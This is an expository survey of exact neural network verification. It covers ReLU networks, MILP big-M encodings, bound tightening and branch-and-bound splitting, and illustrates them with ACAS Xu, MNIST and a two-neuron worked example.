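# Exact neural network verification with mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

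## What an exact verifier is asked to decide

Neural network verification is the problem of deciding whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given region. The answer is either a mathematical proof that it does or a specific input on which it fails. The aim comes from software engineering, where engineers have long used formal verification to prove that a program meets its specification or to find a counterexample (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, *When to Trust AI*, 2023).

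Most exact methods deal with ReLU networks. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs h = max(0, z). This function, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive z unchanged and turns anything else into zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and outputs z directly. Training sets the weights and constants before verification, so the only unknown is the input.

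Since the ReLU has two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. The input space divides into flat-sided regions, and the output is a linear function of the input on each one. Convolutions, max-pooling and, once training is over, batch normalisation preserve this structure (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*). Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid do not preserve it.

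### Two regions and two properties

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) treats the standard example, an image classifier, in detail. Each pixel of a given image has a value between 0 and 1 and may change by at most ε without leaving that range. The allowed images form a box with one dimension per pixel. The network outputs a score for each class, and the property to verify is that the true class has the highest score for every image in the box. An image in the box that violates this property is an adversarial example. The answer covers only the neighbourhood of that one image. Repeating the check for every image in a test set gives the adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change.

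ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has far fewer inputs. An early version stored its decisions in a table of over 2 gigabytes. This raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware would have enough memory, and the developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used those networks as its test case. Each has five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

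One of the ten properties Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder directly ahead and closing. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, its bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, its heading is nearly opposite, and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. They proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it.

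A verifier decides the property as written, and people can write down the wrong one. Katz and colleagues also required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

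### Reducing the property to one number

These two properties have different logical shapes. The classifier must satisfy several inequalities at once, since the true class has to beat every rival. In the head-on encounter it is enough that some other advisory, no matter which, scores below "clear of conflict". Bunel and colleagues bring both into a single form by adding a few fixed layers to the end of the network, so that it outputs one number g(x), positive exactly when the property holds at x. Writing s for the scores:

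- for the classifier, g(x) is the minimum, over all wrong classes j, of s_true(x) − s_j(x);
- for the head-on encounter, g(x) is the maximum, over all other advisories j, of s_clear(x) − s_j(x).

The extra layers need only linear operations and ReLUs, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b) and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

The verifier must decide whether the minimum of g over the region is positive. If it is, the property holds throughout the region, and the minimum is the margin by which it holds. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. The verifier rarely has to find the minimum, because only its sign matters. A proven lower bound above zero is enough to show that the property holds, and any input in the region with g(x) ≤ 0 shows that it fails.

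VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, poses the same question in terms of counterexamples. Each instance consists of a network, a time limit and a specification that describes a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits this description. ACAS Xu was still among the benchmarks in 2026.

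A yes-or-no verifier can also estimate the largest safe perturbation around an input if the robustness question is repeated with larger and smaller regions. In this way, Katz and colleagues found that the limit for one ACAS Xu input was between 0.025 and 0.05. They also tried to prove the much broader property that any two nearby inputs anywhere in the domain receive similar scores. Checking this requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they could prove it only for small networks.

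### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Running the network on one input gives one value of g, which is an upper bound on the minimum. Testers try many inputs, while attack algorithms search for inputs that lower g, often by following the gradient of the network's scores towards a mistake. If either method finds a value of zero or below, the property is false. If neither does, an untried input may still give a lower value than any found so far.

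More testing does little to close this gap. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks with continuous inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and trying just two values for each would take an infeasible 2^784 runs. Resisting known attacks is also weak evidence of safety. Tjeng and colleagues note that several defences against adversarial examples looked successful when published but later failed against a new kind of attack.

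A proof needs a lower bound on g. An incomplete verifier computes one over a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region, along with some it cannot. If this whole set satisfies the property, so does the network. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that violate the property. A complete verifier continues until it finds either a proof or a real counterexample. Both kinds should be sound, meaning that the property is true whenever they report a proof.

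A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, which is a serious qualification. Katz and colleagues tested one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks with a complete method. They proved it for 41, which took about 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one under a time limit. Extending the limit, however, can produce more answers.

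### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show where the difficulty lies. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1],

with the property f(x) > −0.1. In the single-output form, g(x) = f(x) + 0.1. The graph of f is flat at 0 up to x = −0.5, climbs to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Its minimum is 0, so the property is true with a margin of 0.1.

Nobody can read the minimum off a graph when the network has thousands of neurons, so verifiers start by computing bounds. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound forward through the network, one operation at a time. Here the first neuron's input, x + 0.5, lies in [−0.5, 1.5], and the second's, x − 0.5, lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. The ReLU outputs then lie in [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the largest value of the second from the smallest value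 of the first gives f ≥ 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

That bound is correct, but it does not prove the property because −0.5 is below −0.1. It is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons' outputs as independent, although both depend on the same x. The first neuron outputs 0 only when x is at most −0.5, and the second outputs 0.5 only when x is 1, so no single x produces both.

### Stable and unstable neurons

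Lower and upper bounds l and u on a neuron's input z can show that its ReLU is linear over the input region. If l is zero or more, h = z. If u is zero or less, h = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and a verifier has to consider both cases. Both neurons in the example are unstable on [−1, 1]. On the smaller region [0.6, 1], both inputs are always positive, so both neurons are stable and f simplifies to (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1.

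Stability depends on the bounds as well as on the network. A neuron whose input never changes sign still counts as unstable if the bounds on that input are too loose to show this. Tighter bounds can therefore reduce the number of unstable neurons before any search begins.

If k neurons remain unstable, fixing whether each one's input is positive or negative makes every neuron linear, and therefore the whole network. There are 2^k ways to do this, so there are up to 2^k linear cases to check. Some cases contain no inputs. In the example, the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, because x > 0.5 implies x > −0.5, so only three of the four cases remain. But a network with 300 unstable neurons can have up to about 2 × 10^90 cases, and Katz and colleagues observed that listing them all is practical only for very small networks.

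### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check, and a fast algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially) for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. Each network input represents one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A clause with alternatives q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. If these values add up to the number of clauses, the input satisfies every clause. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

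Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the published proof. It set no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, and its method for keeping inputs close to 0 or 1 did not quite work. They repaired both and showed that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than the size of the linear part. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying one-hidden-layer networks remains hard for every input region with an interior.

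*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives evidence that hard networks do not depend on exactly aligned weights. Even with random noise of a fixed size added to every weight, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The theorem is about the worst starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard.

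None of these results proves that verification needs exponential time. P versus NP is still open, so a polynomial algorithm has not been ruled out. To prove sharper lower bounds, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on his blog Computational Complexity. Lower bounds for verification that relied on the hypothesis, such as one in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), no longer have that support, though they may still be true.

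The refutation does not provide a faster verifier. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even on 3-SAT, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

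### Relaxations, integer programs and branch and bound

Practical verifiers try to avoid checking most of the 2^k cases. Their basic tool is the linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Solvers handle large LPs efficiently. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, finding the minimum of g is an LP if linear inequalities define the region, as they do for a box.

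When unstable neurons remain, a verifier can still use an LP by relaxing the problem. It replaces h = max(0, z) with linear inequalities that admit every point on the function's graph and some points off it. Because the relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do, its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. A positive bound proves the property. If the bound is not positive, the relaxed solution may be one the real network cannot produce.

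A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is an LP where some variables must be whole numbers, makes the encoding exact again. For a ReLU network, each unstable neuron gets a variable δ, equal to 0 or 1, that indicates which piece of the ReLU applies. General-purpose solvers accept MILPs directly, but solving them is also NP-hard.

The usual way to solve these problems is branch and bound, which Bunel and colleagues trace to a 1960 paper by Land and Doig. The method computes a lower bound for the whole problem, usually from a relaxation. If that bound does not settle the question, the method splits the problem into subproblems and bounds each one separately. It might split on an unstable neuron, with z ≤ 0 in one subproblem and z ≥ 0 in the other, or divide the input region in half. The search discards any subproblem whose lower bound is above zero, because it cannot contain a counterexample.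 It keeps splitting the others, and ends early if it finds an input with g(x) ≤ 0. When a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, its LP is exact, so a search that splits on neurons must finish.

MILP solvers themselves run branch and bound. They let each δ take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting LP, and split on a δ that comes out fractional. Giving the encoded network to a MILP solver and writing a specialized search for networks are therefore two versions of the same method, with different bounds and splitting rules. In both, a tighter bound lets the solver discard subproblems earlier but takes longer to compute, so it reduces the total time only if the smaller search saves more time than the bound adds.

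## Encoding the network and bounding its neurons

Encoding a network as a MILP lets verification use decades of work on general-purpose solvers. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, estimate that the best MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to both better algorithms and faster hardware.

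Everything except the unstable neurons is simple to encode. The weighted sums are linear equations, a box around the input adds two inequalities per input, and a stable neuron needs only the equation h = z or h = 0.

### The encoding of one ReLU

For an unstable neuron with l ≤ z ≤ u, the constraints are:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 by the first. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds because z is at least l. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h = z by the second. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes h ≤ u, which holds because z is at most u. Each value of δ therefore selects one piece of the ReLU. At z = 0, both values are allowed and give h = 0.

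The numbers u and −l are the big-M constants. Each is just large enough to switch off one inequality when δ selects the other piece. Larger constants keep the encoding exact, but smaller ones may not. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence only for valid bounds. For example, if z can reach 2 but the encoding uses u = 1.5, neither value of δ allows z = 2. The solver would then miss any counterexample with z = 2 and could report a false proof.

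With these constraints for every unstable neuron, the MILP describes the network exactly. The solver can minimise g, or it can add the constraint g ≤ 0 and look for any solution. Fischetti and Jo (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* that running any allowed input through the network gives a valid solution to the minimisation form, whereas in many MILPs even finding one is hard. An attack can therefore supply a good starting point for the solver.

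A maximum over several values, as in max-pooling or comparing a classifier's scores, can be encoded similarly, with one 0/1 variable per value. Tjeng and colleagues first drop every value whose upper bound is below another value's lower bound. In a classifier, this removes classes that cannot have the highest score anywhere in the region.

### Letting δ take fractional values

When the solver relaxes δ to any value between 0 and 1, two upper limits on h depend on it. The limit uδ rises as δ grows, and z − l(1 − δ) falls, because l is negative. The largest h that satisfies both lies where they meet:

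uδ = z − l(1 − δ), so δ = (z − l)/(u − l).

Substituting this δ into h ≤ uδ gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides form the graph of the ReLU between l and u, and the third joins the graph's endpoints. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −lu/(u − l).

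Tjeng and colleagues trace this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ehlers. They note that no convex relaxation can be tighter if only the bounds l and u on z are known. In a network, z is also known to be a sum of earlier outputs, and some verifiers use this to build stronger relaxations across several neurons.

The two-neuron example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1] with the property f(x) > −0.1, shows how much the constants matter. The inputs to its neurons lie in [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 0.5]. An encoding with a single constant M replaces l by −M and u by M. The LP minimises f by making the first neuron's output as small as possible and the second's as large as its triangle allows.

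| Constants | Upper limit on the second output | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| M = 10 for both neurons | (z + 10)/2 | −4.5 |
| M = max(−l, u) = 1.5 for each neuron | (z + 1.5)/2 | −0.25 |
| Separate l and u | (z + 1.5)/4 | −0.125 |

In all three cases the minimum is at x = −0.5. At that point the first neuron outputs 0, and the second receives −1 and so also outputs 0, but the relaxations allow the second output to reach 4.5, 0.25 and 0.125. All three bounds are safe and none proves the property, although the last misses by only 0.025. The bound with M = 10 is looser than the −0.5 from interval arithmetic.

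Once δ has to be 0 or 1 again, all three encodings have the same minimum, 0. The constants affect how long the solver takes but not the answer. Both neurons are in the first layer, so their interval bounds are already exact. Better values of l and u therefore cannot close the remaining gap here, and the solver has to split.

### The first encodings

Several groups published versions of this encoding in 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used one "sufficiently large" M for every neuron. They proved that, for an input set and an output set defined by linear constraints, the MILP has a solution if and only if some input in the first set produces an output in the second. To look for a fault, the user defines the output set as the faulty outputs and runs the solver.

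Lomuscio and Maganti applied this to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons and rates two actions, pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Three of the four properties they checked held. The fourth required the network to rate a push to the right clearly higher when the cart was near the left end of its track and the pole was close to upright. The commercial solver Gurobi took less than a second to find a state that violated this property, in which the cart was at the edge of this zone and still moving left. They report that the controller pushes the wrong way in that state.

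*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) computed the smallest perturbation that changes a classification. In its experiments, a classification counted as changed when at least two other classes scored as high as the original one. The search covered every input that the network classified with a given confidence, which made it much larger than a search around one image. Finding one minimum for a driving-game network with only 70 hidden neurons took 2,247 seconds, even with 360-fold parallel computing.

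They chose a separate M for each neuron by interval arithmetic. For tighter bounds, they also solved a small MILP for each neuron that covered only a few preceding layers. To measure the effect, they asked an easier question, whether a perturbation below a set limit could change the classification of a given image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives some of their times in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

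| Hidden neurons, digit, perturbation limit | Answer | M = 10,000 | Interval bounds | Small MILPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, digit 0, 0.075 | proof | 477.8 | 186.8 | 35.1 |
| 100, digit 1, 0.025 | proof | 516.8 | 763.9 | 40.5 |
| 100, digit 1, 0.05 | counterexample | 0.5 | 0.3 | 328.3 |
| 200, digit 0, 0.05 | proof | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 65.5 |
| 200, digit 1, 0.05 | counterexample | over 3,600 | 261.4 | 3,197.6 |

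The last column also includes a rule about the order of splits, so the bounds may not explain the whole improvement. Across all the MNIST results, compared with interval bounds alone, the extra work shortened ten of the twelve proofs and lengthened all six searches that ended in a counterexample. This is plausible, since a search can stop at the first counterexample it finds, while a proof has to eliminate every subproblem. Cheng and colleagues considered the slowdown on easy instances a minor issue because they aimed to solve hard ones.

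They also wrote, incorrectly, that the small MILPs give correct bounds only if the solver finishes them. Tjeng and colleagues disagree. A MILP solver maintains a proven limit on the optimum throughout its search, so a user can stop it at any time and keep a valid, if looser, bound.

Fischetti and Jo had already computed bounds this way. They worked through the network layer by layer, solved two MILPs per neuron with a limit of five minutes each, and used a separate constant for each side of the ReLU. On their largest network, with 70 hidden neurons, the share of adversarial-example problems solved within 300 seconds rose from 7% to 67%. The 300 seconds exclude the time spent computing bounds, but the bounds held for every possible image, so Fischetti and Jo could compute them once and reuse them.

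### How MIPVerify divides its time

MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, computes new bounds for each test image instead of reusing one set. The bounds cover only the perturbed versions of that image. This smaller region makes the bounds tighter and many more neurons stable.

Recomputing bounds for every image is practical only if most of them take little computation. MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic. If this shows that a neuron's input z cannot change sign, it stops, because the neuron is already linear and a tighter bound would not improve its encoding. Otherwise, it solves an LP to maximise z and, if necessary, another to minimise it. These LPs contain all the preceding layers with their δ variables relaxed, so they capture dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores. The first hidden layer never needs LPs, because the pixels vary independently and interval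 bounds are therefore exact.

Tjeng and colleagues tested each part of the design by removing it and re-verifying an MNIST classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to ε = 0.1. The times are mean seconds per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total | Mean subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| LPs for every neuron, without interval bounds first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
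| Bounds over all images, not the perturbed region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
| One constant M = max(−l, u) per neuron | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 |

The full method spent 98% of its time computing bounds, and for over 95% of the images the solver did not need to split. Starting with interval arithmetic halved the total time without enlarging the search. Computing bounds over all images took less time per image, excluding a one-off computation of about an hour that the table omits, but the search then had to examine hundreds of times as many subproblems. Using symmetric constants added by far the most time, mostly in computing the bounds.

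These ratios come from a favourable case. This classifier was trained to minimise an LP-based estimate of its worst-case loss, which tends to produce a network on which LP-based bounds work well.

### What the exact results showed

For the same classifier, MIPVerify gave a definite answer for every test image, and the adversarial error (100% minus the adversarial accuracy) was exactly 4.38%. Previously, the error was known only to lie between 4.11%, which a strong gradient-based attack had demonstrated, and 5.82%, the upper bound from an earlier incomplete verifier. The attack missed more on networks built to withstand larger changes. For one such network at ε = 0.4, it found adversarial examples for 39.22% of the images, while the exact adversarial error was 48.98%. According to Tjeng and colleagues, these were the first exact adversarial accuracies for MNIST classifiers under this kind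 of perturbation.

Network size was a poor predictor of verification time. Two of the networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but one took 3.52 seconds per image and the other 135.74. The faster network had about 121 unstable neurons per image and the slower one about 546. The difference arose because the slower network was trained on adversarial examples rather than with the LP-based estimate. MIPVerify could also rule out fewer wrong classes in advance for the slower network, about three of nine instead of six or seven.

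The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any complete verifier had handled before. It classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But on average only about 1,906 of its ReLUs, less than 2%, were unstable, and the network misclassified 72.93% of the unperturbed test images. The result shows that a complete verifier can process a network of this size if training has made almost all of it linear around each image, but an accurate network of the same size might be harder to verify.

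MIPVerify could not determine the exact adversarial error of a much smaller network, which had a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs and an error of 4.18% on unperturbed images. It could only place the adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%. About 298 neurons were unstable, MIPVerify could not rule out any wrong class before running the solver, and the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on 16% of the images. An incomplete verifier matched to the network's training method proved robustness for 372 of the images that timed out.

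Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero, and rescaled the rest. The range narrowed to 15.03–18.26%, while ordinary error rose only to 4.22%. These figures apply to the altered network, so they help only someone who can deploy it instead of the original.

### How much tightening pays

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) later measured the trade-off on other networks in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. They trained 1,080 small networks with one to ten hidden layers and minimised their outputs, the same kind of problem as minimising g. Interval bounds typically grew exponentially with depth. LP bounds were on average about half as wide and cut the solver's time by 43% on problems it could solve with either kind of bound, but they did not substantially increase the number of problems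 solved within the 300-second limit.

The next step up is to solve a full MILP for each bound. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) found that LP bounds were usually close to the MILP bounds and at worst twice as large, in a network with ten hidden layers. They recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb. Very crude bounds did as well on shallow networks, and MILP bounds gave the best results on the deepest. Their verification times leave out the time spent computing the bounds, which makes the MILP bounds look better than they are, particularly if each set of bounds is used for only one image.

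Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, compute each neuron's bounds with a partial MILP, a compromise between the LP and the full MILP in which only a few δ variables must be 0 or 1 and the rest are relaxed. To choose those few, they first solve one LP and use its solution to estimate which ReLUs loosen the bound most. In their fully connected networks, about 48 variables stay binary for bounds in the second hidden layer, about 21 in the third and fewer after that, because each problem grows with depth. Badilla and colleagues had suggested computing the most computationally intensive bounds in the deepest layers instead, but did not test that arrangement. Liao and colleagues found that, on one network, more accurate bounds in the second layer made those in the third much tighter.

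They also compared several methods on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which runs branch and bound on graphics processors, left 50% of the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds each. A full MILP with a limit of 10,000 seconds verified no more images than α,β-CROWN did. Running α,β-CROWN for ten seconds and then partial MILPs on the remaining images left 13% undecided, at an average of 46 seconds per image. On the CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN decided every image, taking about 2 seconds per image. Bounds that take long to compute are not worthwhile on a network like that, but on the small, hard one they settled far more images than a longer search did.

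Many current verifiers use the MILP encoding only for problems that faster methods can't settle. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives very small networks to Gurobi when quick bounds fail, but on harder networks it calls Gurobi only when a subproblem has no unstable neurons left. *FocusBranch* (2026), which deals with images where only a few pixels may change, called a MILP solver in 7.4% of the instances it verified and settled the others with bound propagation and a search designed for neural networks.

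## Splitting the problem: branch and bound built for networks

A general MILP solver does not use the fact that its constraints describe a network. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) set out to measure how much better a search written for networks performs. They described branch and bound in general enough terms to include earlier verifiers, which let them change one part at a time. In the extended version, Bunel and colleagues (2020) added a better rule for splitting on neurons and tested it on convolutional networks.

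### One algorithm with three open choices

The search keeps a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound on g. It also stores the smallest value of g found so far, which is an upper bound on the minimum. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a subproblem from the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it.
3. For each part, compute a lower bound on g, and get an upper bound by running the network on an input from that part.
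4. If this upper bound is the smallest so far, store it and discard every open subproblem whose lower bound is higher.
5. Add the part to the list if its lower bound is below the stored upper bound. Otherwise discard it.

The smallest lower bound on the list is a lower bound for the whole region. To find the minimum, the search continues until this bound and the stored upper bound are nearly equal. For verification, the search can start with the upper bound set to zero, and the property is proved if the list becomes empty.

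This leaves open the search order (which subproblem comes next), the splitting rule and the bounding method. Bunel and colleagues always take the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. The order matters mainly when the property is false, because a good order leads to a counterexample sooner. The length of a proof depends on the splits and the bounds.

It also depends on the margin. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation of the whole problem gives f ≥ −0.125, which is enough to prove f(x) > −0.2, but f(x) > −0.1 needs a split. Bunel and colleagues saw the same pattern on a set of small digit classifiers, where properties with a large margin were easy for every method, whether true or false, and those with a small margin were much harder.

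### Reluplex and Planet in these terms

Reluplex, the method behind the ACAS Xu proofs of Katz and colleagues, comes from research on logical satisfiability, and its description does not mention branch and bound. It assigns a value to every variable, and these values may violate constraints while the method runs. It first repairs the linear constraints, then a ReLU whose output does not match its input. Repairing the ReLU may break a linear constraint again. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits that ReLU into its two phases.

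In the algorithm above, the repairs correspond to the search for an upper bound, since a complete repair yields a counterexample. The bounding method is a relaxation with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u. The last constraint limits h by a constant, whereas the triangle relaxation uses a sloping line. On the two-neuron example, the relaxation with the constant limit gives f ≥ −0.5, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

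Planet, the tool in which Ehlers introduced the triangle relaxation, fixes the phase of one neuron at a time and checks after each step whether the relaxation still allows a counterexample. Its relaxation is the tighter of the two, but Planet builds it only once and has no rule for preferring one neuron over another. It can report a counterexample only after fixing every neuron. Both tools also record impossible combinations of phases so they can skip them elsewhere in the search.

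Bunel and colleagues saw room to improve by recomputing the bounds l and u after each split and choosing the splits more carefully.

### Splitting the input or splitting a neuron

Both tools split on neurons, but a verifier can also split the input region. Halving the range of one input gives two smaller, nonempty boxes, and each can tighten the bounds on every neuron in the network. Splitting a neuron removes that neuron's relaxation error entirely but does less to tighten the bounds in earlier layers. Some combinations of neuron phases also contain no inputs, and the search has to detect them. However, neuron splitting must eventually end, whereas an input range can be halved indefinitely.

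The number of inputs usually determines whether to split input ranges or neurons. With five inputs, halving each range a few times produces small boxes. With 784 pixels, halving one range changes little, because each neuron depends on many pixels, and halving every range once would produce 2^784 boxes. Splitting a neuron by the sign of its input instead restricts all the pixels it depends on at once.

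*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) compared the two kinds of split in one tool, with the same bounding method. On 186 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each, input splitting proved 138 and left one undecided, while neuron splitting proved 83 and left 61 undecided. Neuron splitting did better on 100 robustness properties of a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. PyRAT proved eight without any splitting. Input splitting added none, while neuron splitting brought the total to 32.

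### What each split does in the example

The example is f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], and a proof needs a lower bound above −0.1 in every subproblem. The table gives the LP bounds after one split. "Kept" means that an unsplit neuron has the same l and u as before the split.

| Split | Intermediate bounds | Lower bounds on f |
|---|---|---|
| Second neuron | kept | 0 and 1 |
| First neuron | kept | −0.125 and −0.125 |
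| First neuron | recomputed | 0 and 0 |
| Input, at x = 0 | kept | −0.125 and 0.25 |
| Input, at x = 0 | recomputed | 0 and 0.5 |

Splitting the second neuron proves the property immediately. If its input is at most 0, its output is 0, and f equals the first neuron's output, which is never negative. If its input is at least 0, its output is x − 0.5, and the first neuron's output is at least x + 0.5, so f is at least 1.

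Splitting the first neuron does not remove the error, which comes from the second neuron's unchanged triangle relaxation. When the first neuron's input is at most 0, x is at most −0.5 and the first output is 0. The relaxation still allows the second output to be as high as (x + 1)/4, which is 0.125 at x = −0.5, so the bound is −0.125. When the first neuron's input is at least 0, the bound is x + 0.5 − (x + 1)/4, which is also −0.125 at x = −0.5.

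Recomputing the bounds fixes this. In the first half, x lies in [−1, −0.5], so the second neuron's input lies in [−1.5, −1]. The neuron is now stable with output 0, and f = 0. In the other half, the neuron's input lies in [−1, 0.5] instead of [−1.5, 0.5]. The smaller triangle limits its output to (x + 0.5)/3, so f is at least two thirds of x + 0.5, which is never negative there. A verifier can therefore make up for a poor split by tightening the bounds, or choose a better split that makes this unnecessary.

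### Two rules for choosing the split

Computing LP bounds for every candidate split would be the most reliable way to choose one, but it takes far too long. Both rules that Bunel and colleagues propose replace the LP with a fast bound that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. This bound replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line of slope u/(u − l). The line is the upper side of the triangle if a larger h would lower g, and the parallel line through zero if a larger h would raise g. One backward pass from g to the input then gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box can be computed directly. The bound is valid but loose. On the whole example it gives −0.375, while the LP gives −0.125.

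The first rule, BaBSB (for "smart branching"), splits the input. For each input dimension, it halves the range and computes the fast bound for both halves. It scores the split by the lower of the two bounds and chooses the dimension with the highest score. Each decision therefore requires ten fast bounds for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for an MNIST image. BaBSB then recomputes all the intermediate bounds by LP and solves one more LP for the lower bound on g.

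BaBSR ("smart ReLU") splits neurons. Computing two fast bounds for every unstable neuron would again take too long, so it estimates only the part of the change that arises at the neuron itself. Let b be the constant the neuron adds to its weighted sum, and let r = u/(u − l). Let ν be the rate at which g falls as the neuron's output rises, according to the backward pass. The score is

s = | min(rνb, (r − 1)νb) − r·l·max(0, ν) |.

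The last term measures the relaxation error that the split removes. The triangle's upper side has height −rl at z = 0, which loosens the bound only if a larger output lowers g, that is, if ν is positive. The first term measures how the split changes the contribution of b. Before the split, b enters the bound with slope r, and afterwards with slope 0 in one subproblem and slope 1 in the other. The bound changes by rνb in the first case and by (r − 1)νb in the second, and the minimum is the less favourable of the two.

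One backward pass computes ν for every neuron, so BaBSR can score all of them with about as much computation as a single fast bound. The score ignores the split's effect on other neurons. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing in their data that the terms they keep usually dominate if the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes.

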